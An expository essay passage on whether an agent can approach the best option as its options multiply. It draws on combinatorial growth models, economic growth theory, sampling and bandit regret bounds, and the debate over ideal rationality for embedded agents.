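The biologist Stuart Kauffman made this the basis of a theory of the "adjacent possible", which *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) defines as all the unexplored elements that are one step away from existing. The bicycle, for example, became part of it only when people already had wheels, chains and metal tubing. Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, study a simple rule for how the number of objects M changes from one time step to the next:

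$$\text{change in } M \;=\; \sum_{i=2}^{M}\alpha_i\,\frac{M!}{i!\,(M-i)!}\;-\;\mu M$$

The fraction is the number of ways to choose i objects from the M that exist (M! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to M). The factor αᵢ is the share of these groups that turn into new objects. This share usually gets smaller as i grows, because large groups are harder to combine. The last term subtracts the objects that die out or become obsolete, where μ is the share lost at each step.

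If every combination succeeds and nothing dies out, two objects become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10^38. One step later, the count is far larger than the number of particles in the observable universe. The rule overcounts a little because it repeats the same combinations at every step. Cortês and colleagues correct for this and get 2, 3, 6, 59 and then about 6 × 10^17, which is almost as explosive.

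Growth is much slower at first if few combinations succeed. With a success rate of one in ten thousand, a world with two objects needs about 7,800 steps to reach the explosion, while a world with ten objects needs about 20. The difference is so large because each new object at least doubles the number of possible combinations, since it can replace an old object in any combination that was already possible. Making large combinations harder only postpones the explosion, and extinction prevents it only if μ is above a critical value. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* also mentions models in which the ageing of old elements sometimes prevents the explosion.

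*Is There a 4th Law for Non-Ergodic Systems That Do Work* (2022) claims that a close variant of the equation roughly describes 2.8 million years of human tools. A rough fit is weak evidence, because many equations produce a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise. The equation also puts no limit on how many combinations people can try in one step. Cortês and colleagues suggest a version in which the number of inventors limits invention, but leave it for later work.

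### When ideas are plentiful and research is not

The economist Martin Weitzman had already modelled such a limit. In *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998), he compares research to the work of an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones. His main conclusion is that growth depends less on our ability to generate new ideas than to process them into usable form.

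Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate his equations. Let A be the number of useful ideas and C(A) the number of combinations of some fixed size, such as pairs. Each period brings H new combinations, called seed ideas, and some of them become useful:

$$H(t)=C(A(t))-C(A(t-1)),\qquad \text{new useful ideas}=H\,\pi\!\left(\frac{sY}{H}\right)$$

Y is the economy's output and s is the share of it that goes to research, so sY/H is the research money available for each seed idea. The function π gives the probability that a seed idea becomes useful, which is zero with no spending and rises as spending increases.

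Going from 100 useful ideas to 110 adds 1,045 new pairs. To see what happens when seed ideas become abundant, suppose a research budget of 100 units is split evenly among them, and an idea that receives x units succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−x). With 100 seed ideas, 63 succeed. With 1,000, about 95 do, and with a million, almost exactly 100. The share of seed ideas that succeed falls from 63 per cent to a hundredth of one per cent, but the number of successes approaches a limit that depends only on the budget.

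Weitzman's economy can therefore grow at a steady rate forever while leaving almost all its possible ideas undeveloped. Tsur and Zemel add that this growth is not guaranteed when research spending is a choice. It then continues only if the long-run return on capital is higher than people's impatience and the economy starts with enough capital. If the economy starts with too little, it eventually stops growing, however many combinations remain.

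The premise about speeds is clearly true in this model, but the conclusion about optimal choice does not follow from it. The model distinguishes useful ideas from useless ones but does not rank the useful ones, so we cannot use it to tell whether an economy that tried a millionth of its options missed far better ideas or only ones about as good as those it found.

### The value of the untested options

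A simple sampling model also accounts for the options' values. Suppose an agent has tested m of N options, chosen at random. Testing an option reveals its exact value, and the agent uses the best one it has found. Let N be 2^t and m be t² at time t. At t = 20, the agent has tested 400 of about a million options, or 0.04 per cent. At t = 40, it has tested 1,600 of about 1.1 trillion, or roughly 0.00000015 per cent.

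The economist Charles Jones proves a result that makes this model easy to solve. In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022), he considers independent draws from any continuous distribution. Write F̄(x) for the probability that a single option is worth more than x. The best of m options is worth at most x only if all of them are, which has the probability

$$\Pr(Z_m \le x) = \big(1-\bar F(x)\big)^m$$

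where Z with the index m is the value of the best option found. Now choose x so that F̄(x) equals c/m for some fixed number c. The probability becomes (1 − c/m)^m, which approaches e^(−c) as m grows, whatever the distribution. It follows that, apart from a random factor that averages one,

$$\bar F(Z_m) \approx \frac{1}{m}$$

So the next option the agent tests has about a 1/m chance of beating its best so far. Jones compares this to weather records. If the climate is stable, the chance that a given day sets a new record after K days of measurements is 1/K. The same formula, with N in place of m, describes the best option that exists.

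Uniform values between 0 and 1 give the gentlest case. Here F̄(x) is 1 − x, so the best of m options is worth about 1 − 1/m. For the exact average, picture m random points on a line of length one. They divide it into m + 1 pieces of equal average length, and the piece above the highest point is one of them. The average gap between the best option found and the best available is therefore

$$\frac{1}{m+1}-\frac{1}{N+1}$$

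This is about 0.0025 at t = 20 and 0.0006 at t = 40.

Next, let the values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which has no upper limit but makes high values rare. F̄(x) is e^(−x), so the best of m options is worth about ln m. Its exact average is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m. One way to see this is to think of the values as the lifetimes of m light bulbs that do not wear out with age but fail at random, each lasting one year on average. The first failure takes 1/m of a year on average, the next takes 1/(m − 1), and the last remaining bulb takes a full year. For large m, the sum is close to ln m + 0.58. The constant cancels when we subtract, so the gap is about

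$$\ln N-\ln m=\ln\frac{N}{m}$$

It grows from 7.9 to 20.3.

Search falls even further behind when values follow a Pareto distribution, which economists use for quantities such as wealth, where a few cases are enormous. With an exponent of 2, F̄(x) is 1/x² for x above 1, and the best of m options is typically worth about √m. The best find divided by the best available option is then about √(m/N), or 0.02 at t = 20 and 0.00004 at t = 40.

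| Values of the options | Measure | t = 20 | t = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on 0 to 1 | Gap to the best | 0.0025 | 0.0006 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | Gap to the best | 7.9 | 20.3 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | Best found ÷ best available | 0.02 | 0.00004 |

In all three cases, the agent's best find is typically among the top 0.25 per cent of options at t = 20 and the top 0.06 per cent at t = 40, while the number of better options it has missed grows from about 2,600 to about 690 million. These better options all fit into a tiny interval at the top of the scale if values are uniform, but some are worth tens of thousands of times as much as anything the agent has found if values are Pareto.

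A growing number of options therefore does not by itself prevent optimisation. Whether it does depends on the upper tail of their values, meaning how much more the rare best options are worth than very good ones. All three agents have more options than they can search, so that fact alone does not show which of them we resemble.

The uniform result holds for any fixed distribution with an upper limit. Suppose that 1 per cent of options lie within a chosen margin of that limit. The chance that 400 random tests all miss them is about 1.8 per cent, and for 1,600 tests it is about one in ten million. These chances do not depend on N, so an agent with bounded values can approach the best option even as the share of options it searches shrinks toward zero, much as a player can approach the top score in the game of endless puzzles whose points halve.

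But the distribution must stay fixed. An upper limit on value helps only if options near it remain reasonably common. Suppose exactly one option is worth 1 and all the others are worth 0, however many there are. These values are bounded too, but the chance that the agent has found the good option is m/N, which falls towards zero as more worthless options are added.

The choice of t² tests is also arbitrary, and an agent that improves itself may learn to test options faster. In the exponential case, if it could test the square root of N options, its best find would approach half of the best available, although the gap in points would still grow. If it could test one option in a hundred, the gap would stay at about 4.6 points and shrink as a share of the best available. In the Pareto case, an agent that tests one option in a hundred would remain at about a tenth of the best. Faster search therefore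 helps most where the tail is thin, and whether the agent gets closer to the best can again depend on whether we measure the difference or the ratio.

### Which tail do real options have?

The economist Paul Romer, who studied growth through new ideas, liked to point out how many combinations a children's chemistry set allows. Jones reports that at one of Romer's early seminars, George Akerlof asked whether most of them were like chicken ice cream, possible but not worth making. Jones builds his growth model around this question of how value is distributed across combinations.

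In the model, a recipe is any combination of N ingredients, so there are K = 2^N recipes. Each recipe's productivity is an independent random draw, and the economy uses the most productive recipe. If productivities follow an exponential distribution, the highest is about ln K = N × ln 2, which is proportional to the number of ingredients. If researchers add 2 per cent more ingredients each year, productivity eventually grows by 2 per cent each year.

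Samuel Kortum showed in 1997 that steady growth is also possible when the number of draws grows only exponentially, but only if the values drawn have a Pareto tail. Jones shows that a thinner tail is enough if the number of draws grows as fast as the number of combinations, though the tail can't be too thin or too thick. Draws from a normal distribution give steady growth at half the rate at which the number of ingredients grows. If the logarithm of productivity is normally distributed, growth keeps accelerating. With a Gompertz distribution, whose tail is far thinner than an exponential one, productivity rises by roughly the same amount each period, so its percentage growth fades away.

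Jones's model assumes that search keeps up, so its result is not evidence that it does. The economy uses the best recipe in its "cookbook", which contains every combination of the ingredients researchers have evaluated. Adding a twenty-first ingredient means learning the productivity of about a million new recipes, and adding a forty-first means learning about 1.1 trillion. Jones makes the pace of this work depend on the number of researchers and on how many ingredients they have already evaluated, but once they have evaluated an ingredient, they know all its recipes. In the terms of the sampling model, m equals the size of the whole cookbook, so the gap to its best recipe is zero.

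If researchers could test only N² recipes, the best one they found with 40 ingredients would be worth about 7.4, compared with about 27.7 if they could test them all. Under the same limit, if the number of ingredients grew exponentially, productivity would rise only linearly, so its growth rate would fall towards zero. Jones's model explains how an economy can keep improving when it can evaluate enormous numbers of recipes, but it doesn't establish whether a real agent can do so.

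Jones offers evidence for his account over Kortum's. With a Pareto tail, a steady flow of valuable ideas is enough for exponential growth, because new ideas bring improvements in proportion to what already exists. With a thin tail, the improvements are small, so the flow has to increase exponentially. Jones finds that the yearly numbers of patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers have risen substantially. This favours the thin tail, although these counts also depend on patent law and on how academics build careers.

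*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats long-run growth as the product of the effective number of researchers and their productivity. It finds that in various industries, products and firms, research effort has risen substantially while research productivity has fallen sharply. Its best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. Achieving that doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If the pace of doubling is the same, each researcher contributes less than 6 per cent of what a researcher contributed then.

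Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* accepts that ideas are getting harder to find by Bloom and colleagues' measure, which relates research effort to percentage growth, but asks why that measure should be the benchmark. A team that raises output from 1 to 2 and later from 10 to 11 makes the same absolute gain both times, but its percentage gain falls from 100% to 10%. Chip makers and economists still have good reasons to care about percentages, since a new chip competes with the last one.

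Even if we accept the finding as it stands, we cannot infer from it whether the gap to the best option is closing. In all three versions of the sampling model, after m tests, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1/m, so records become rarer. To double its best find, an agent must square its number of tests if values are exponential, from 400 to 160,000. With Pareto values it needs four times as many tests. With uniform values, once its best find is above a half, no amount of testing will double it. Ideas could therefore get harder to find both for an agent that has nearly reached the top and for one that falls further behind every year. Bloom and colleagues measure how much effort the next improvement takes. To learn how much improvement remains, we would also have to know the value of options nobody has tried.

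### Learning from a growing crowd of experts

The sampling agent tests options one at a time. Machine-learning researchers have studied a much easier problem in which the learner sees how every option performs, including the ones it did not choose. For example, a weather forecaster might hear many experts' predictions each day, announce her own forecast, and then see whether it rained. She can compare every expert's record, so she never has to give up a good forecast to learn about another expert.

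If the experts state probabilities, a common score is the loss −ln p, where p is the probability they gave to what happened. A forecaster can start with equal weights on M experts, announce the weighted average of their probabilities, and then multiply each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to the outcome. The probability she gives to the whole series of outcomes is then the average of the probabilities the experts gave it, which is at least 1/M of the best expert's. Her regret, the amount by which her total loss exceeds the best expert's, is therefore at most ln M, however long the series. This limit is about 6.9 for a thousand experts and 13.8 for a million.

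*Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (Mourtada and Maillard, 2017) extends this to a set of experts that new ones can join at any time. A new expert has no record to weigh, so the method treats it as if it had agreed with the learner on every earlier day and gives it the learner's own past losses. The learner's regret against any expert, counted from the day that expert arrived, is then at most ln M, where M is now the total number of experts that have arrived.

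Regret per round approaches zero if the logarithm of the number of experts, ln M, grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T. If T² experts have arrived after T rounds, the regret per round is at most 2 ln T / T, or about 0.014 after a thousand rounds. The number of experts can also grow faster than any fixed power of T, for example as 2 to the power √T. But if it doubles every round, the bound stays at ln 2, or about 0.69, per round. That bound is worthless for yes-or-no questions, because always answering "50 per cent" also achieves it.

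Mourtada and Maillard get a finer result by giving later arrivals less initial weight. The regret against a particular expert then has the bound

$$\ln m_{\tau}+\ln\tau+\ln(1+\ln T)$$

where τ is the round in which the expert arrived and m with the index τ is the number of experts who arrived in that round. Those who come later hardly matter. Suppose the crowd doubles every round, and take an expert who arrived in round 20 along with about half a million others. After a thousand rounds, the learner's total regret against this expert is at most about 18, or 0.02 per round. The learner does well against every early expert although the crowd has become unimaginably large. Against an expert who arrived in round 990, however, the bound is about 694 for only 11 rounds of forecasting, which guarantees nothing useful.

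Whether the learner keeps up therefore depends on what we compare it with. Suppose we compare it with a sequence of experts that switches to a better newcomer whenever one arrives. If one expert joins each round and the sequence switches k times, the bound on total regret over T rounds is (k + 1) ln T. With five switches in a thousand rounds, this is 0.04 per round. With 200 switches it is 1.4 per round, which is too large to be useful. The bound per round vanishes only if the number of switches grows more slowly than T / ln T, so the learner is guaranteed to keep up only when newcomers rarely take the lead.

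Mourtada and Maillard also allow the comparison sequence to return to earlier experts. If it alternates among a small pool, their method incurs the extra loss of finding an expert among all those available once for each member of the pool, rather than at every switch.

This would be harder in practice than the logarithms suggest, because the learner has to process every expert's advice in every round, so its work grows in proportion to the number of experts. A set that starts with one expert and doubles every round contains about 1.1 trillion after forty rounds. An agent of limited size would run out of time to process the advice long before a lack of statistical evidence became the constraint.

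### When the agent learns only from what it tries

Most choices reveal nothing about the alternatives. A patient who takes one drug does not find out how another would have worked. Statisticians call this kind of choice a multi-armed bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. Each option is an "arm" with an unknown average reward, and the agent must balance trying new arms against using the best one it knows.

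*Ballooning Multi-Armed Bandits* (Ghalme, Dhamal and colleagues, 2020) lets up to one new arm arrive at every step and compares the agent with the best arm available at that step. Standard methods can fail badly here because they try every arm at least once. If a new arm arrives at each step, they only ever try new arms, even if the best arm was there from the start and every later arm is worse.

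Ghalme and colleagues prove that no method always succeeds, even a more careful one that ignores some new arms. Their hard case resembles the single good option in a diluted pool. One arm has an average reward slightly above a half, all the others average exactly a half, and the good arm is equally likely to arrive at any step. An agent that tries few new arms will probably miss it. An agent that tries many has too little time to identify the good one and benefit from it. Regret therefore grows in proportion to time, and the average shortfall never vanishes. This is complaint (b), a gap that does not shrink, even though every reward lies between 0 and 1.

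The result changes if the best arm tends to arrive early or if most arms arrive early. The agent can then study new arms for the first part of the available time, ignore later arrivals and use what it has learned, and its regret per step goes to zero. Neither condition fits an agent whose best options are always still to come.

*Multi-Armed Bandits with Arriving Arms* (Zheng, Xu and Yang, 2026) begins with a real example from medicine. Non-small cell lung cancer had one approved targeted therapy in 2003 and 36 targeted therapies and immunotherapies by 2025. A trial that fixed its list of treatments at the start would soon be out of date. The paper's method first tests new options, called arms, briefly against the established ones, and only those that pass compete for a full share of the trials.

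If K arms have arrived after T trials, they show that the main part of the regret is, up to a constant factor, at most

$$\sqrt{K\,\ln K\cdot T}$$

Dividing by T gives a regret per trial of about √(K ln K / T). With 36 arms, and ignoring the constant, this is 0.36 after 1,000 trials and 0.036 after 100,000. But if one new arm arrives for every ten trials, the bound doesn't shrink. For an agent that sees only its own results, the bound shrinks only if the number of arms grows more slowly than the number of trials, whereas for one that sees every result, the number of arms can be almost exponential in T.

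Even this guarantee needs an assumption about progress. Once the method can tell that an arm is inferior, later arrivals must not increase the arm's shortfall by more than a constant factor. Zheng and colleagues consider this assumption mild, and it probably is for cancer drugs over the length of a trial. But it excludes cases where an arm looks slightly worse than its current rivals and far worse than later ones, which is roughly what someone who expects ability to keep growing would predict.

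Similarity among options can make search much easier. *Graph Feedback Bandits on Similar Arms* (2025) points out that an agent doesn't need to study a new option separately if the option's average reward is very close to that of options it has already told apart. A thousand new options may then include only a few that are really different. What matters is how many distinctions the agent has to make, and this number may grow slowly even when the number of options grows very fast.

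### Options whose value depends on the agent

In all these models, the agent has no control over which options appear. In the bandit models, for instance, it cannot affect when new arms arrive or how much reward they give. An embedded agent, by contrast, creates many of its own options, and its choices determine which others it will have later. An agent that learns chemistry can then run thousands of experiments that it could not have run if it had learned the violin instead.

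The sampling model and Jones's growth model also assume that the values of options are independent, but real options are often valuable only in combination. Suppose an agent can acquire 40 skills, each worthless alone, and one pair is worth 10 points. Testing the skills one at a time would not help the agent find that pair, and there are 780 pairs to try. If the valuable combination has three skills, there are 9,880 candidates, and acquiring one of the three would give the agent no evidence that it was getting closer.

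Dependence between options can also help. Bardhi and Callander's *Recombinant Search* models researchers who use the results of past ideas to choose which new idea to try. In the model, an idea's success is related to that of its neighbours, so every test gives some information about untested ideas. Predicting how well a new idea will do generally requires considering everything explored so far, which is hard, but it is easier when research builds closely on earlier work. An agent that searches this way can do far better than one that picks at random, but it could also settle on a good region and never find a better one elsewhere.

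The models also give each option a fixed value, which may be their least realistic assumption for an agent that changes itself. A textbook that is useless to a beginner may be excellent a year later, and a calculating trick may stop being useful once the agent has a faster processor. Old test results then go out of date. In the uniform case, the agent has made 1,600 tests by t = 40, but only 79 of them in the latest step. If each step changes the agent so much that earlier results no longer apply, its gap is about 0.0125 instead of 0.0006. The gap still closes, because the agent tests more options at each step than at the one before. With only ten tests per step, the gap would stay at about 0.09, even though every value is bounded and options near the top remain common.

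If the agent's goals also change, testing options faster would not help it decide whether to rank them by its old goals or its new ones.

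## Choosing the best procedure when every procedure is among the options

Economists and statisticians who model search usually decide beforehand how the agent searches. An embedded agent can also look for better ways to search, and then its own methods of choosing are among its options. To pick the best one, it seems to need a theory of ideal reasoning. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues that the best-known theories of this kind cannot guide such an agent, and that it makes no sense to want a version of them for embedded agents. He first made the argument in 2018 in a comment on *Embedded World-Models*, a post from Demski and Garrabrant's series on embedded agency. He then published it separately as *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?*

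### A rule that searches every strategy

In his account, theorists usually begin with a set S of practical strategies, meaning those that an agent could carry out. The agent's observations give it some evidence about which of them work well. The theorists then define an ideal rule R, which is to find the best strategy in S given those observations and follow it. Most theories use a softer version, a weighted average of all the strategies that gives more weight to those that have performed well. R can compete with the best strategy in S because it has access to them all. But R is usually not in S itself, since no agent could search through every practical strategy. Theorists accept this because they want to describe ideal behaviour, which nobody has to carry out.

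Suppose a chess computer has ten seconds for each move, and S is the set of programs that each fit in its memory and always answer in time. If S contains exactly a million programs, R would run all of them for a single move, which would take up to ten million seconds, or about 116 days. The computer could instead run ten quick programs for just under a second each and combine their answers. But if a program that does this fits in the memory, it is already in S.

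The argument depends on this last step. Any search that an agent can complete is one member of S. Averaging several models and preferring simple ones may both be good ideas, but a designer who builds these ideas into a working agent has only chosen a particular member of S. R adds the benefit of searching more widely than any agent can. He concludes that no practical strategy can use the lessons specific to the ideal.

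### Three ideal reasoners

His first example is Solomonoff induction, where S contains the computable predictors and R is the weighted mixture of all of them, which is not itself computable.

The second is an algorithm for reasoning about logical facts. Somebody who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of π can be unsure whether it is a 7, although thinking alone would settle it. Standard probability theory does not allow this kind of doubt. If the digit is a 7, a perfect reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) instead treats probabilities as prices in a market. Programs called traders buy and sell shares in sentences, and each share pays one dollar if its sentence is true. If a share in some sentence costs 30 cents and a share in its negation costs 40 cents, a trader can buy both for 70 cents and is guaranteed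 a dollar, regardless of what the sentence means.

Each day, the algorithm adds another trader to a combined portfolio. The first trader has a weight of a half, the second a quarter and the tenth about a thousandth. The algorithm then finds prices at which the portfolio can make at most a tiny profit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, at these prices, no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A trader is "efficient" if its computing time on day n stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

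These traders are S, and the algorithm that combines them is R, which may take longer than any of them. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that this standard of efficiency is not crucial to the definition. One could use only very fast traders, but an algorithm that runs more and more of them would still be slower than each one. The guarantee also does not include a deadline, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable formula gives, for every provable sentence, a day by which its price will be close to a dollar.

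The third example is a Bayesian reasoner that knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. It assigns consistent probabilities to all the statements it can build from its hypotheses with "and", "or" and "not". Five yes-or-no hypotheses allow 32 combinations of answers and about 4.3 billion different statements, one for each set of combinations. Ten hypotheses allow about 10^308 statements. A finite agent can handle a few hypotheses but not all the statements it could build from them. He thinks this example fits his pattern less well than the other two.

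### Two meanings of "approximate"

A critic of these ideals considers it misleading to defend them by saying that good practical methods approximate them. He compares this to saying that a strong chess player approximates the rule of asking every possible player for a move and trusting those with better records more. The player's moves will resemble the ones this rule would pick, but the player has not consulted anybody. He also compares such ideals to a joke theory of rationality that says to do the most rational thing and stay hydrated. Most rational behaviour agrees with this theory, but the advice about water has nothing to do with its success.

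One commenter on *Embedded World-Models* objected that this confuses behaviour with implementation. When people say a neural network approximates a function, they mean it gives similar outputs, not that it calculates them in the same way. The reply was that this distinction matters because a description of ideal behaviour cannot explain why one implementation comes close to it and another does not.

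The distinction also limits what the argument shows about optimality. An agent is near the optimum if it obtains nearly as much value as the best policy, however it arrives at its actions. The chess player may therefore be close to optimal without resembling R in any other way. The argument assumes this is possible, because it includes the concession that anyone following a very good strategy will tend to behave much as R would.

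### Shortened and sampled searches

Another commenter also drew a counterexample from chess. Minimax, a theoretically optimal way to play, considers every possible continuation and assumes that both sides always choose their best moves. No computer can do this for a whole game, but a program that looks a few moves ahead and then estimates who is winning plays quite well. The impractical ideal therefore seems to have produced a practical method. A different commenter suggested considering only three or four promising moves at each step. If every position allows 30 moves, looking five moves ahead involves about 24 million sequences. Considering only four moves at each step reduces this to 1,024.

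He answered that an optimum usually has many descriptions, and that cutting them short can give very different results. He gave the example of π, which is the sum of various infinite series. Leibniz's series begins 4 − 4/3 + 4/5, and its first ten terms add up to 3.0418, about 0.1 off. A series of Euler's, printed by Princeton ACM, begins 2 + 2/3 + 4/15, and its first ten terms add up to 3.1406, about 0.001 off. Both sums are shortened versions of π, so being a shortened version of π cannot explain why Euler's is more accurate.

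This is a good answer to the claim that any shortened ideal will be useful. But minimax does help a designer, because it defines what the estimate at the cut-off should measure, which is the result of the full search. It can do this because it searches over moves rather than chess programs, so building a practical program is different from picking an option from the set it searches. By nostalgebraist's own account, an ideal based on search can have practical implications if its search space leaves out something an agent could do. Minimax meets this condition, but a search over all feasible programs does not.

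Some practical methods search through strategies by testing a small sample of them. Neural architecture search, for example, tries out designs for neural networks. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) simulates a simple search of this kind with a million policies, whose utilities are the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. The agent draws policies at random until it accepts one. About 5 per cent of the policies have a utility above 0.9, so an agent that accepts the first of these it finds needs about 20 draws on average. As in the sampling model with bounded values, this average does not depend on the total number of policies if their utilities keep the same pattern.

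This sampler is an effective practical strategy, so it is also a member of S. Whether it works depends on which policies it tends to draw and how it judges them, and R does not help with either. Theories of ideal reasoning may still have inspired useful methods. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that Solomonoff's basic approach of consulting many experts, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity is now common in statistics and machine learning. They hope that a few fast traders could do something similar for logical reasoning in a limited field, though they had not tested this.

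The blogger thinks the influence has mostly gone the other way. People preferred simple explanations long before Solomonoff, and researchers did not derive neural networks from Bayesian principles. The success of methods that combine many predictors cannot settle this disagreement, because people could have invented them without the ideal.

### An ideal that belongs to its own class

Another objection concerns the claim that R lies outside S. A commenter pointed out that one can define Solomonoff's method within a wider class of predictors, called enumerable semimeasures. A program can approximate the probabilities of such a predictor from below, but there may be no way to compute how close the approximation is. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, explain that a suitably weighted mixture of the whole class is itself a member, so in this case R is in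 S.

The mixture also performs almost as well as any other member. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* gives the guarantee as

$$M(x)\;\ge\;2^{-K(\rho)}\,\rho(x)$$

where M(x) is the probability that the mixture gives to a series of observations x, ρ(x) is the probability that some other member of the class gives it, and K(ρ) is the length in binary digits of the shortest program that specifies ρ. If that program has ten digits, the mixture gives at least 1/1,024 of the probability that ρ gives, however long the series is. In terms of the loss −ln p, it falls behind by at most 6.9 in total, just like a forecaster who starts with equal weights on 1,024 experts.

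The objection is correct, and it shows that R can belong to the class it searches. But the class contains R only because it is no longer limited to practical strategies. It also contains the mixture, which no computer can run exactly. The commenter accepted that the method still fails as a theory of embedded agency, because it predicts only computable environments. The original problem remains for agents with a time limit, because averaging a thousand ten-second programs takes nearly three hours, so the average is not itself a ten-second program.

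### Limited resources or embeddedness

Another critic thought the argument had little to do with embeddedness, because AIXI is a poor model for any agent with limited resources, whether or not the agent is part of its world. The critic added that an agent like AIXI could be part of its world if that world could also do things no computer can. The first reply was that this only repeats the pattern one level up, because an ideal rule would then have to search through the powerful strategies that such a world contains. When the critic mentioned work on reflective oracles, which allow very powerful agents to reason about one another, nostalgebraist agreed that it was relevant. He added that such a theory may explain why an unlimited agent is well designed, but cannot be used to judge whether a real robot is.

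The critic is right about the main argument. The chess computer with ten seconds for each move could be entirely separate from the board, as Alexei is from his video game, and R would still be out of its reach. Demski and Garrabrant count being smaller than the world as part of embeddedness, so for them limited resources are part of the subject. But showing that being inside the world creates a special difficulty requires a further reason. One candidate is that an embedded agent's thinking uses the time and energy it needs for acting, and that the agent can also use them to change how it thinks.

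### The layer that nobody examines

In a later essay, nostalgebraist illustrates this with a story about an agent that pauses a slow calculation to look for a faster one, and finds it almost at once. The agent then develops a procedure for deciding when to do such research, and soon finds a way to improve that procedure too. It keeps adding layers until a dumb, fast predator eats it.

He divides what an agent knows and does into an interior, which the agent examines and improves, and a boundary, where its limited resources force it to stop. A company might review its projects, and then review how it conducts those reviews. If it never examines the second kind of review, that is its boundary. It could add a third review to examine the second, but then nobody would be examining the third. Any explanation of why the company spent its last hour as it did eventually relies on something the company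 has not checked.

Other writers had already described this regress. Ortega and colleagues put it in symbols. Suppose an agent wants the policy π with the highest utility U(π), but finding it takes too much work. It could subtract the cost C(π) of evaluating each policy and look for the best compromise:

$$\max_{\pi}\;U(\pi)\quad\longrightarrow\quad\max_{\pi}\;\big[U(\pi)-C(\pi)\big]$$

But the new problem is also a search for a maximum, and usually a harder one. Solving it uses resources that C does not include. If the agent subtracts a term for those resources as well, it faces a third problem, and so on.

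Ortega and colleagues conclude that an agent can never take full account of its own resources for thinking. They suggest modelling it as improving its answer until something interrupts it. An observer could describe its final choice as the best compromise between utility and cost, although the agent never calculated that compromise. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) also allows the agent to stop, accepting a less than optimal choice at the highest level, and questions whether "optimal" has a meaning for an analysis that one can always extend. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) describes the regress as a repeated choice between acting on the latest result and computing further, and reports that the economist Barton Lipman studied whether such a sequence settles down.

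Readers of nostalgebraist's essay suggested other ways to stop adding layers. The higher layers might soon look so similar that one layer could improve itself as well as the layer below. Or the agent could stop when the returns become small, as engineers do when they tune machine-learning systems. Nostalgebraist accepted that any solution is probably pragmatic, but thought this would leave us without a theoretical basis for judging agents as capable as ourselves. Another reader proposed logical induction as a final layer, since it keeps track of which rules of thumb work without needing a separate method to check them. But the same reader admitted that it is so slow that the predator would eat an agent that used it. Garrabrant and colleagues also say that their algorithm does not decide what to think about.

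He also worried that an agent could never catch up on checking its own quick decisions. If it makes one every second and each takes a minute to check, then in an hour it makes 3,600 decisions and can check at most 60. However, an agent that uses the same rule for thousands of decisions can check the rule once. The backlog keeps growing only if the agent needs new rules faster than it can check them.

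### A hundred hours to spend

A small example shows what the regress does to the idea of a best plan. An agent has 100 hours to produce as much as it can, and starts at a rate of 1 unit an hour. Each hour that it spends on improving its method adds 0.1 to this rate. It can also begin by studying how to improve its method, and each hour of this study adds 0.01 to the 0.1. If it studies for i hours, improves its method for m hours and then acts for a hours, its output is

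$$a\,\big[\,1+m\,(0.1+0.01\,i)\,\big],\qquad a+m+i=100$$

| Study of how to improve (hours) | Improving the method (hours) | Acting (hours) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0 | 45 | 55 | 302.5 |
| 26 | 36 | 38 | 530 |
| 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 33⅓ | 515 |
| 50 | 49 | 1 | 30 |

The third row shows the best plan in whole hours. The last row shows the agent from the story, which has an excellent method but almost no time left to use it.

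The agent could add a fourth activity, in which each hour adds 0.001 to the 0.01. The best output then rises to about 683. A fifth activity, ten times weaker than the fourth, raises it to about 725. A sixth on the same pattern is worth time only if the agent has about 110 hours or more. Although the agent could always examine another layer, there is still a best plan, and it uses only five activities. The regress therefore does not establish complaint (a), that no best option exists.

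It does show why the agent may be unable to find that plan. The calculation used the exact value of each hour, which a real agent would have to estimate. If it spent 20 hours working out the best division between the original three activities, it would have 80 hours left and could produce at most about 301 units. It would do slightly better by skipping both the planning and the study and spending 45 hours on its method. The statistician I. J. Good had this situation in mind in 1952 when he wrote that "less good methods may therefore sometimes be preferred", a remark quoted in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now* (2011).

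An agent that divides its time equally, without planning, gets 97 per cent of the best three-way result. But if studying how to improve has no effect, equal division produces only 144 units, less than half of the possible 302.5. Whether an unexamined rule comes close to the best plan therefore depends on facts that the agent has not checked.

### A best program that the agent cannot identify

The same holds for the chess computer. For any given set of opponents, at least one of its million programs scores highest. A computer that runs such a program is optimal by the standard of bounded optimality, which *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* defends. The program need not illustrate any general principle of reasoning. The paper considers how a philosophy department might choose its doctoral students, and concludes that the best procedure may be neither elegant nor illuminating.

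A best member of S can therefore exist even though the agent cannot search S for it. Nostalgebraist's argument also does not establish complaint (b), that the gap to the best option never shrinks. The computer might already be running the best of its million programs, or one that loses only one more game in a thousand than the best does. The argument shows only that the computer could not use R to find this out.

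A designer with a thousand such computers could test every program on a hundred moves in about twelve days, and then install the one that did best. R is therefore practical for the designer, though not for the chess computer, so an ideal that an agent cannot use itself may still guide the people who build it. An agent that redesigns itself has no designer with more resources to run these tests. If it also gives itself more memory or a faster processor, it adds programs to S, and the program that was best for the old machine may not be best for the new one.

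## Learning to act optimally in a world with fixed rules

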